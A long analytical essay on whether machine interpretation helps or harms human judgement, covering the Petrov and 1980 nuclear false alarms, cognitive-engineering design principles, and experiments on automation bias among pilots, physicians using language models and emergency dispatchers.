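People who want to keep human judgement in charge of machines often cite Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received warnings from Soviet satellites. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a screen indicated that the United States had launched a missile. The system then reported four more launches. It rated the reliability of its warning at the highest level.

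Petrov had to assess the warning and report to his superiors. According to Chatham House, he checked readings from other satellites, which agreed with the warning, but bad weather prevented visual confirmation. He recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that radar operators told him they had registered no missiles. The rules required him to rely on the computer anyway. He telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction, then waited. After 23 minutes with no explosions, he knew he had been right.

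The satellite had probably detected sunlight, not the glare of missile engines. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suggest in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that high clouds over a missile field in Montana reflected the sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up, sending much more light into the satellite's sensors than the designers had expected.

Petrov's reasoning closely fits the data/frame model. The computer's warning suggested a frame, an American attack, but he expected such an attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also doubted that the warning could have passed 28 or 29 checks so easily. He knew the system was new and unreliable, and according to Chatham House he had been debugging its main computer for several weeks. He had a scientific background and was on duty only because a colleague was ill. He told the BBC that the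 other officers on his team "were taught to give and obey orders", and he thought any of them would have raised the alarm.

Critics of machine interpretation argue that people could lose the knowledge they need to question it. Petrov could question the computer because he had worked on its faults and knew something about nuclear war from other sources. An officer who had only ever watched the system and passed on its warnings might have had no grounds for doubt.

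But popular accounts exaggerate Petrov's role. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* presents him as deciding whether to authorise a retaliatory attack. In fact, he reported to supervisors, who reported to the general staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may also have gone to the general staff automatically. And the Soviet Union probably planned to launch its missiles only once it was under attack, according to Chatham House, so a mistaken report from Petrov might not have started a war.

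Petrov's success is also weak evidence of good judgement in general. He later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. No country has ever attacked the Soviet Union or the United States with nuclear missiles, so an officer who dismissed every warning would so far have been right every time. One of Petrov's main arguments, that a real attack would involve more missiles, might also have failed in a real attack. Soviet leaders feared a strike designed to destroy their command, and such a strike might have begun with only a few missiles.

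The case shows that a person can reject a confident machine interpretation under great pressure, which counts against the view that such systems inevitably displace sensemaking. A program that required radar to confirm the satellite warning might also have caught the error, so the case does not show that only a person could have done so. The Soviet Union apparently chose a technical remedy the following year, when it began using another satellite to view the missile fields from a different angle.

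American operators had handled false warnings less well three years earlier. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what happened. Early on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American nuclear bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first warning, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

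The operators' satellite and radar data showed no attack. NORAD, which analysed the warnings from all the sensors, also reported detecting nothing. Yet the displays kept changing, and one showed 220 missiles as having already landed. According to a Senate report, every command post was soon convinced that the displayed data were false, but an officer still escalated the emergency conference, and an airborne command post took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later the error recurred, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

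The cause was a faulty 47-cent chip that inserted the number 2 into messages from NORAD. The operators disbelieved the numbers, so no sophisticated analysis had displaced their judgement, but they followed their procedures anyway. Knowing that a machine is wrong may therefore do little good if the checklist doesn't allow for that conclusion.

### People have always relied on filters

Maps, gauges and staff officers also affect what a leader notices. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, point out that military staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the available information. Each section of a staff summarises its part of the situation and passes its judgement to the commander, so AI would be taking over work that staff officers have long done. Human staffs have faults too, and Richards and Arrington cite an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings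 without the knowledge they need.

The same objection applies to the example of the hidden patients. A tired official could ignore a report about frightened families just as easily as a program could. The analysts in Paulus and colleagues' experiment used no AI, and they still lost sight of the district with the most cases.

Smith answers that AI affects the thinking behind a strategy, whereas earlier technologies mainly changed how it was carried out. That distinguishes AI from a map or a radar, but not from human staffs, who also generate options and question assumptions.

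People could usually question older filters, such as staff summaries, at the pace of the work. A commander who doubts a summary can ask the staff officer which report it came from and whether anyone has confirmed it. Bainbridge argued that if people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, it must use methods they understand and work at a speed they can match, even when that is less efficient. A tool that writes plans in seconds does not meet these conditions unless people slow down to examine the plans. A language model can answer questions about its plan, but people then have to check those answers too.

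The false alarms of June 1980 show the value and limits of questioning a display. Strategic Air Command could call NORAD and learn that the sensors had detected nothing. But the bomber crews still started their engines, so being able to question a display does not guarantee that people will act on the answer. If the numbers had come from an AI system that nobody at NORAD understood, the call might not have settled anything.

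This answer also narrows the case against machine interpretation. If the concern is whether people can question the filter, an AI system they can understand and keep up with need not displace their judgement any more than a good staff does. The objection then applies only when AI is used faster than people can follow, or in ways that hide how it reached its conclusions.

Richards and Arrington report that the best-performing tool in the Air Force's third DASH experiment came from a vendor that had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before the software received the problem. People had therefore done some of the sensemaking in advance, and that work can easily go unnoticed. To question the resulting plan, a commander would need to know what those people had changed or left out, as well as how the software chose its answer.

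## The case that design and organisation decide the outcome

At DASH 3, the vendor's staff and software produced the winning plans together, so the software's score is a poor guide to how well another crew would do with it. This suggests a third view of decision support, in which researchers judge the people and the machines as one system.

Many of those who think design and organisation decide the outcome are cognitive engineers, who study how people and machines share mental work. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods called people and machines working together a "joint cognitive system". Gary Klein, one of the psychologists behind the data/frame model, and Mica Endsley, who developed the three-level model of situation awareness, have argued similarly. They doubt that machine interpretation is generally helpful or harmful to people, because the same algorithm can be either.

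### One algorithm, opposite results

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods of Ohio State University tested this idea on an early warning tool for hospital patients. In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. The researchers compared four displays: one without AI, one with a predicted chance of an emergency, one with annotations that highlighted relevant vital signs, and one with both.

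Participants did 53 to 67 percent better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96 to 120 percent worse with the most misleading ones. The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that unaided participants found easy, but participants who saw its predictions still followed them and mistook emergencies for routine cases.

An average can hide this, as a rough calculation shows. At the midpoints, participants gain 60 percent from a good prediction and lose 108 percent from a bad one. If one prediction in twenty were bad, they would do about 52 percent better on average, and a hospital that looked only at the average would buy the tool. But for one patient in twenty, they would do far worse than with no tool. Morey and colleagues therefore want testers to report results separately for cases where the AI does well, does moderately and fails, a method they call Joint Activity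 Testing.

According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, the students were mostly undergraduates. They worked from a screen, whereas the neonatal nurse who noticed a limp arm had the baby in front of her, so the experiment fits remote monitoring better than bedside care. It also doesn't show how experienced nurses on a ward would perform.

People using a language model can likewise perform worse than the model does alone. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots assessed medical scenarios well in the laboratory, but volunteers who consulted them identified the problem only about 35 percent of the time. People who used search engines identified it more than 40 percent of the time. The chatbots dated from late 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the facts they need from users.

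Organisation matters as well as the display, since an alert is useless if nobody is free to respond. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports on 11 hospitals where a deterioration score from Epic alerted rapid response teams. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the death rate fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18 percent. These figures can't separate the effect of the score from that of the teams. A cognitive engineer would regard the two as one intervention, but their separate effects matter to a hospital that can afford only one.

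### What a machine team member would need

In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) asked what automation would need to work as part of a team. They started with what teamwork requires of people, who must intend to cooperate, behave predictably, accept direction and help maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions that let them understand one another.

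A decision support system has to be predictable, because the people working with it can plan their own actions only if they know roughly what it will do. Making the system adaptable can make it less predictable. For example, if a dispatcher's software learns to hide the kinds of calls she usually ignores, she can no longer tell whether an empty screen means that no calls have come in or that the software has hidden them.

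An automated system also has to be directable, so that people can change what it is doing when conditions or priorities change. Klein, Woods and colleagues suggested policies, which are limits on a system's behaviour that people can alter while it runs. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) had already argued that systems need to be observable as well as directable, so that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next.

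Finally, the automation has to signal its intentions and its limits. When ice builds up unevenly on an aircraft's wings, the automation can correct for the lost lift without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation is close to the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. An alarm set at a fixed threshold tends to sound either too early, which annoys people, or too late. The automation should instead report the change as it develops, as a good co-pilot would by mentioning that the controls were getting heavier.

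Directability is the quality that current language models come closest to having. Anyone can redirect one in ordinary words, which was a distant prospect in 2004. Agentic systems are harder to redirect because they carry out long series of actions on their own. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that such systems can change their plans as they go, so agreeing on an output at the start is not enough. The person in charge has to keep checking what the current plan is.

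Language models do worse on predictability. *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) describes the models' "jagged intelligence", which combines superhuman performance on some tasks with brittle failures on others. Experience with human colleagues misleads users here, because a colleague who solves a hard problem can usually solve an easier one. Updates make the models even harder to predict. In *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association, says it wants developers to retrain users after every software update.

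A language model can state a plan and answer questions about it, so it partly meets the requirement to signal intentions. It is much less reliable at signalling its limits. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) extended Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley gave the example of ChatGPT mixing facts with fabrications, which leaves users unsure how far to trust it. She also argued that people find it harder to recognise a system's faults as the system improves. If she is right, better models will not remove the problem, because users will see fewer errors and get less practice at spotting them. Her claim that AI only recognises statistical patterns is less convincing now that models can work through many unfamiliar problems.

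Some of the missing qualities may have to come from the software around the language model. *Governing the Transition to Action* compares three kinds of language-model system for simulated air traffic control. Only the design that combines agents with a knowledge graph, a structured record of facts and the relations between them, could satisfy the paper's requirements. These include keeping a model of the current situation and monitoring the system's own performance. Some of the requirements remain research problems even for that design.

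### When expert intuition deserves trust

Even when a machine is predictable and directable, someone still has to know when to redirect it. Klein had spent much of his career documenting good intuition in firefighters and nurses, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his documenting errors in judgement. They expected to disagree about experts, but after several years of discussion they published a shared conclusion in 2009.

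Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue reminds the expert of something they have learned. This can work only if the environment is regular enough for cues to reliably predict what follows. The expert also needs a chance to learn those connections through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

When these conditions are missing, an expert can be confident and still be wrong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would become good officers, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease and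 made his predictions seem correct.

Algorithms have similar requirements. Their builders need the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and some assurance that conditions will not change. Algorithms are consistent, which helps most when cues are weak. They can also outperform people in highly regular environments, because people's attention occasionally lapses. Kahneman and Klein agreed that people should still supervise algorithms.

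### A sepsis ward, a wildfire and a nuclear alert

A sepsis ward meets the two conditions fairly well. Infection produces early signs, and nurses see many patients and get laboratory results soon enough to learn from them. Kahneman and Klein cite research on neonatal nurses who detected infections before blood tests came back positive. Some of the cues these nurses used had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. An algorithm trained on data from adults could therefore misdiagnose those babies.

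Hospitals also have enough cases to train a model, but it may perform worse when used elsewhere. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in nursing, cites commercial sepsis models whose performance deteriorated in real use across several sites. Some models also rely on nurses' judgement. CONCERN, a warning system described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, computes its score partly from how often nurses check a patient. If nurses began to check only the patients it flagged, the system would lose the independent judgement it depends on.

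A large wildfire only partly meets the conditions for reliable intuition. Fire responds to wind, slope and fuel in regular ways, and crews get immediate feedback on small fires. But few people see many extreme fires, and experience with ordinary ones can make them overconfident about extreme ones. The crew at Mann Gulch expected a 10:00 fire, one they could contain by 10:00 the next morning, because they knew such fires well. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, who have had no chance to learn how that building will behave.

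Models of fire spread have a related weakness. Pak and Mostafavi (2025) argue in *Situational Awareness as the Imperative Capability for Disaster Resilience* that real disasters often differ from the scenarios planners and modellers anticipate. A model based on the physics of fire may handle a new combination of wind and slope better than one trained only on past fires, but it still needs correct wind and slope data.

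Nuclear alerts are the worst case because an officer can learn what sensor faults look like, as Petrov did, but has no real attack to learn from. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance can acquire an illusion of skill. A trained model would also lack real examples of an attack. Engineers could train it on real rocket launches, but they would have to invent the attacks, using the same assumptions about the enemy that officers already hold.

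A novel crisis can therefore make both the expert and the trained model less reliable. The expert may feel as confident as usual, and the model's score may look normal. A general language model might still reason its way to a useful explanation, but without similar cases nobody can measure how often it would be right.

People and models are supposed to catch each other's mistakes. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on responsibility in medicine, hypothesises that human–AI systems with dependent errors are less robust than equally accurate ones with more independent errors. HFES describes one way this dependence arises, in which people anchor on the AI's recommendation and then look for facts to confirm or reject it. A nurse who sees the AI's score before seeing the patient no longer gives a fully independent opinion. In an unfamiliar crisis, the most valuable human contribution may be to recognise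 that it is unfamiliar, an ability Klein regards as a mark of expertise.

### Making the view testable

This third view can seem to explain any outcome, because it credits the designers when a system helps and blames them when it harms. Endsley cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Investigators attributed both to a system that pushed the nose down, and pilots lacked adequate training in turning it off when it activated in error. Endsley blames Boeing for overlooking the human side of its technology. She may well be right, but a critic of automation could use the same crashes to argue that the system should never have had that power, and someone else could use them to call for a more reliable system.

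HFES thinks developers should be liable for their systems' performance because users often cannot know the systems' limits. That may be fair, but blaming designers instead of pilots does not show what design would have worked.

To make the view testable, designers would have to state their predictions before seeing the results. They could build two displays for one algorithm and rate each on how well it meets the 2004 requirements. They would then predict that comparable staff, working on the same cases, would catch more of the algorithm's errors with the higher-rated display while still accepting its correct output. If repeated trials found no such difference, the requirements would be a poor guide to design, and if no display made much difference, the whole view would be hard to defend.

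The nurse experiment comes close to such a test, and its result is awkward for designers. Annotations highlighting the relevant vital signs, which seem a sensible way to help people check a prediction, made no significant difference. Performance collapsed even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Defenders could reply that the annotations were badly designed, but unless they say in advance what result they expect, they could give the same reply to any unfavourable result. Morey and colleagues conclude that testing people and AI together is currently the only reliable way to predict the effect. This is good advice for a hospital, but it also implies that general design principles cannot yet predict the effect reliably.

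Cognitive engineers disagree about which principles to use. Woods and Bradshaw have criticised scales of automation for treating people and machines as interchangeable, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). Endsley and Kaber defend the scales as a systematic way to work out how automation affects awareness, workload and performance.

### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on six questions:

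- Do people use good advice and catch bad advice often enough for a fallible machine to improve their decisions?
- Does advice change how people reason about a situation, or only what they finally choose?
- Can a team keep a shared understanding when a machine does part of the interpreting?
- When AI speeds up military targeting, do people still have time to judge each target?
- Does having to answer for a decision make people think harder, or does it only settle whom to blame?
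- Can designers preserve human sensemaking without giving up the speed and accuracy that make machine interpretation attractive?

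## Whether people use good advice and catch bad advice

Suppose a system gives the right answer with probability *p*. People accept its right answers at rate *a*, and when it is wrong they still reach the right answer at rate *c*. The person and the system together are then right with probability

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*

If a system is right 90 percent of the time, and people accept 95 percent of its right answers and correct 20 percent of its wrong ones, they will be right 87.5 percent of the time (0.855 + 0.020 = 0.875). Someone who is right 80 percent of the time alone would therefore do better with the system. But the system alone, or someone who always followed it, would be right 90 percent of the time.

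The formula assumes that people who reject correct advice end up with a wrong answer. This holds when only one answer can be right, as when a dispatcher decides whether a patient is in cardiac arrest, but it is too pessimistic when several answers would do. A dispatcher who rejects one good route for an ambulance, for example, may pick another. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than sending an ambulance to someone who has fainted.

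In this example, the system is wrong 10 percent of the time, and people lose 4.5 percentage points of accuracy by rejecting its right advice. To match the system, they would have to correct 45 percent of its errors. Matching a more accurate system is harder. If a system is right 99 percent of the time and people still reject 5 percent of its right answers, they will be right only about 95 percent of the time, even if they correct every error. People can therefore do better with a tool than without it and still do worse than the tool would alone.

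### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured how often people make omission and commission errors. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

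The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and for another six it gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent of the same events for students without it. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions. Only one aided student followed none of them, and 23 percent followed all six.

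Across all 100 events, however, students with the aid did better. They responded correctly to 88.7 events and those without it to 83.7, according to Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA. The abstract of the published paper states that students without the aid did better, which matches the results for the events on which the aid failed, but not the total. In the formula's terms, the aid was right 88 percent of the time. The students accepted 94 percent of its right advice and corrected 47 percent of its errors, so together they did about as well as the aid would have done alone.

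The students guessed that the aid announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent, so overconfidence in the aid does not explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. However, the participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and their errors put no one's life at risk.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave pilots who normally flew computerised aircraft a false warning of an engine fire during simulated flights. Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment of this kind in which the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators they could use to check for a fire. Virtually all of the pilots still shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other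 signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' own answers count against the defence that shutting down the engine was the safer choice because an airliner can fly with one engine off, whereas a fire might destroy it. They may have believed they had checked, since Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. In a separate experiment reported by Aviation Today, 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of those using paper checklists.

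Training reduced commission errors a little. In a second experiment by Skitka, with 144 students, those taught about both kinds of error followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many unannounced events. Telling students they had to verify every instruction made no reliable difference, and neither did giving them a partner.

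### Physicians with language models

A language model can give a physician a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which might be harder to dismiss than a wrong message on a cockpit display. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. A randomly chosen half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other half received unaltered recommendations.

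Physicians offered the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half the cases contained planted errors, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

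Random assignment makes the trial good evidence that wrong advice causes worse diagnoses, even among physicians who have learned to be sceptical. It does not show that these physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because they all had access to it. An error in half the cases is also far more than a physician would expect in ordinary use.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians with and without help. The researchers built CORA, which uses a language model to answer questions about skin conditions and cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and citations and could change their own answer.

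With CORA's advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so it was more accurate alone than the physicians were with its advice. These counts and those from the student experiment are detailed enough to fill in the formula.

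| | System alone | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected | Person with system | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 80% |
| Students, Skitka and colleagues | 88% | 94% | 47% | 88.7% | 83.7% |
| Physicians, Chanda and colleagues | 87.5% | 90% | 34% | 82.6% | 70.8% |

"Accepted" here includes cases in which the person would have been right anyway.

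The physicians' 34 percent has two causes. When they started with the right answer and CORA contradicted it, they kept it only 65 percent of the time. And in nearly half the cases where CORA was wrong, the physician had also started with a wrong answer and never found the right one. Asking people to be more vigilant would not help much in such cases, because they do not know the right answer.

Physicians were much more likely to keep a right answer when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's wrong one (23 of 25 cases) than when they thought at least one did (8 of 23). These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. The design also cannot separate the benefit of CORA's advice from the benefit of thinking about a question twice.

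Written questions leave out much of a consultation, such as deciding what to ask. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during a randomly selected portion of the consultations. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it.

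This experiment also has a control for wrong advice, because the assistant ran in the background even when the doctors could not see it. When its leading suggestions were wrong, the doctors put one of them first 55.8 percent of the time if they could see them and 38.8 percent of the time if they could not. The difference could be due to chance (P = .09). The second figure shows that a difficult case can lead a doctor and a machine to the same wrong answer independently, so a study that counted every shared mistake as automation bias would exaggerate the problem. The doctors could not use any other diagnostic aids, which probably made the assistant look more helpful than it would in a real clinic. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

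Physicians did better when they were shown which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so the physicians were partly following other models that had caught ChatGPT's errors. Such ratings may well be useful, but the result is weak evidence of how well physicians catch errors themselves.

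Physicians can also fail to benefit from a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median score was 76 percent for those who could use a language model and 74 percent for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources. Some physicians may have asked it the wrong questions, and others may have seen a good answer and rejected it.

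A more recent trial by Everett and colleagues had a better result. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from language models, reports that physicians in the trial improved whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but still did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Emergency dispatchers who missed correct alerts

Dispatchers have to recognise cardiac arrest over the telephone so they can tell the caller how to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether alerts from a machine-learning model could help them. The model analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen second by second, from September 2018 to the end of 2019. When it detected a possible cardiac arrest, the dispatcher was randomly assigned to see an alert or not.

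The main analysis covered 654 calls in which the patient was in cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5 percent when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .15). Yet across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85 percent of cardiac arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5 percent. Dispatchers did not recognise the arrest in 22 of the 318 calls with a correct alert on the screen.

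Blomberg and colleagues conclude that the dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. The recognition rates are weak evidence for this, because the trial could have shown only a small benefit. It included only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers recognised nine out of ten of those without help. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points.

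The timing is stronger evidence. The model raised its alert about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, so they could have saved that time by acting on it immediately. But average recognition time was about 1.7 minutes in both groups, and dispatchers were not significantly more likely to start CPR instructions when they saw an alert.

### Why dispatchers may reasonably doubt an alarm

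Dispatchers may have had a good reason to hesitate. Suppose 1 percent of calls involve a cardiac arrest, and an alarm detects 90 percent of arrests but also goes off in 5 percent of other calls. Out of 10,000 calls, 100 involve an arrest, and the alarm goes off in 90 of these. It also goes off in 495 of the other 9,900 calls. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, are true, so a dispatcher who dismissed every alarm would be right about 85 percent of the time.

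The real alerts in Copenhagen were similar. The model's false positive rate was 2.6 percent, but cardiac arrests made up only 0.7 percent of calls, so just 17.8 percent of its alerts were correct. When dispatchers themselves suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8 percent of the time, so they had some reason to trust their own suspicions more than the model's alerts.

Dismissing an alarm that is probably false can still be a mistake. In the hypothetical example there are 5.5 false alarms for every true one, so acting on all of them is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one more arrest is more than 5.5 times the harm of a false alarm. For a cardiac arrest it almost certainly is. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in the trial, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but this would have required 1,519 more ambulance responses. That is about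 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised, and a 2.7 percent increase in ambulances dispatched.

Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how many more patients would survive and who else would have to wait for an ambulance. Dispatchers may also have information that changes how likely an alert is to be correct. If the caller says the patient is talking, for example, ignoring the alert is sensible. A low compliance rate therefore does not by itself show that people rely too little on the alerts. An investigator also has to ask which alerts people dismissed and what else they knew at the time.

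### Results across many experiments

Individual trials vary enough to support either side of the debate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences between groups as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

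People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23). The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as in most diagnosis and target identification. In tasks such as writing or drawing, people with AI seemed to do better than either alone, although this gain was not statistically significant.

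The result also depended on who was better at the task alone. When people were better, they and the AI together outperformed either one, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55 percent accurate alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81 percent accurate alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, which would mean that human oversight works worst where the AI most outperforms people.

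Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and draws on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. It shares almost no studies with the earlier analysis, but the pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The confidence intervals of the old and new estimates overlap, so the new estimate does not show that this loss has grown.

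The negative figure warrants some caution. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone. Using whichever of two performers scored higher as the standard makes it slightly too hard to beat, because the higher score partly reflects luck, especially in small experiments. A hospital also has to choose whether to rely on its doctors or its software before it knows which will be better. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step.

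In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference, but in the analysis of newer studies, people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Dividing the work between people and AI was also associated with better results. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses because experiments that used explanations may have differed in other ways. In medicine, *AI Consilium* cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with language models did better on average than clinicians alone, though the effects varied and the underlying studies had a substantial risk of bias.

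### Experience and knowledge of AI

Experience seems to help people catch errors, but not enough to make them reliable at it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a category supposedly suggested by a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

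Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. The suggestions were right for 70 percent of those last 40 mammograms, so the formula gives an overall accuracy of about 62 percent for the inexperienced group and 71 percent for the very experienced one. Only the very experienced radiologists did about as well as the suggestions alone.

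Other research is more encouraging about experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online workers, who had little knowledge of the task or stake in the result. All four studies without evidence of the bias used experts on tasks that resembled their real work, and the three that found the bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. This count ignores the studies' size and quality, and the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task. But it suggests that experiments with online workers exaggerate how readily professionals follow bad advice.

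Experts do not necessarily learn from an AI's mistakes, however. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians treated a series of these patients and saw results showing that both groups were equally sensitive. According to the paper's subtitle, they still struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. The usual remedy for over-reliance is to let people see the system fail, but people in a crisis have fewer chances to see this than the physicians did.

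People's knowledge of AI, separate from their knowledge of the task, can affect how they use its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national security setting, with help from either a human or an AI decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the researchers described the aid as highly competent.

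A short training course could conceivably move people from distrust to excessive trust. The experiment cannot show this, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI instead of training them. People who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in education or interest in the task. The participants were members of the public, so the results may not hold for people who make such identifications for a living.

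### Time pressure

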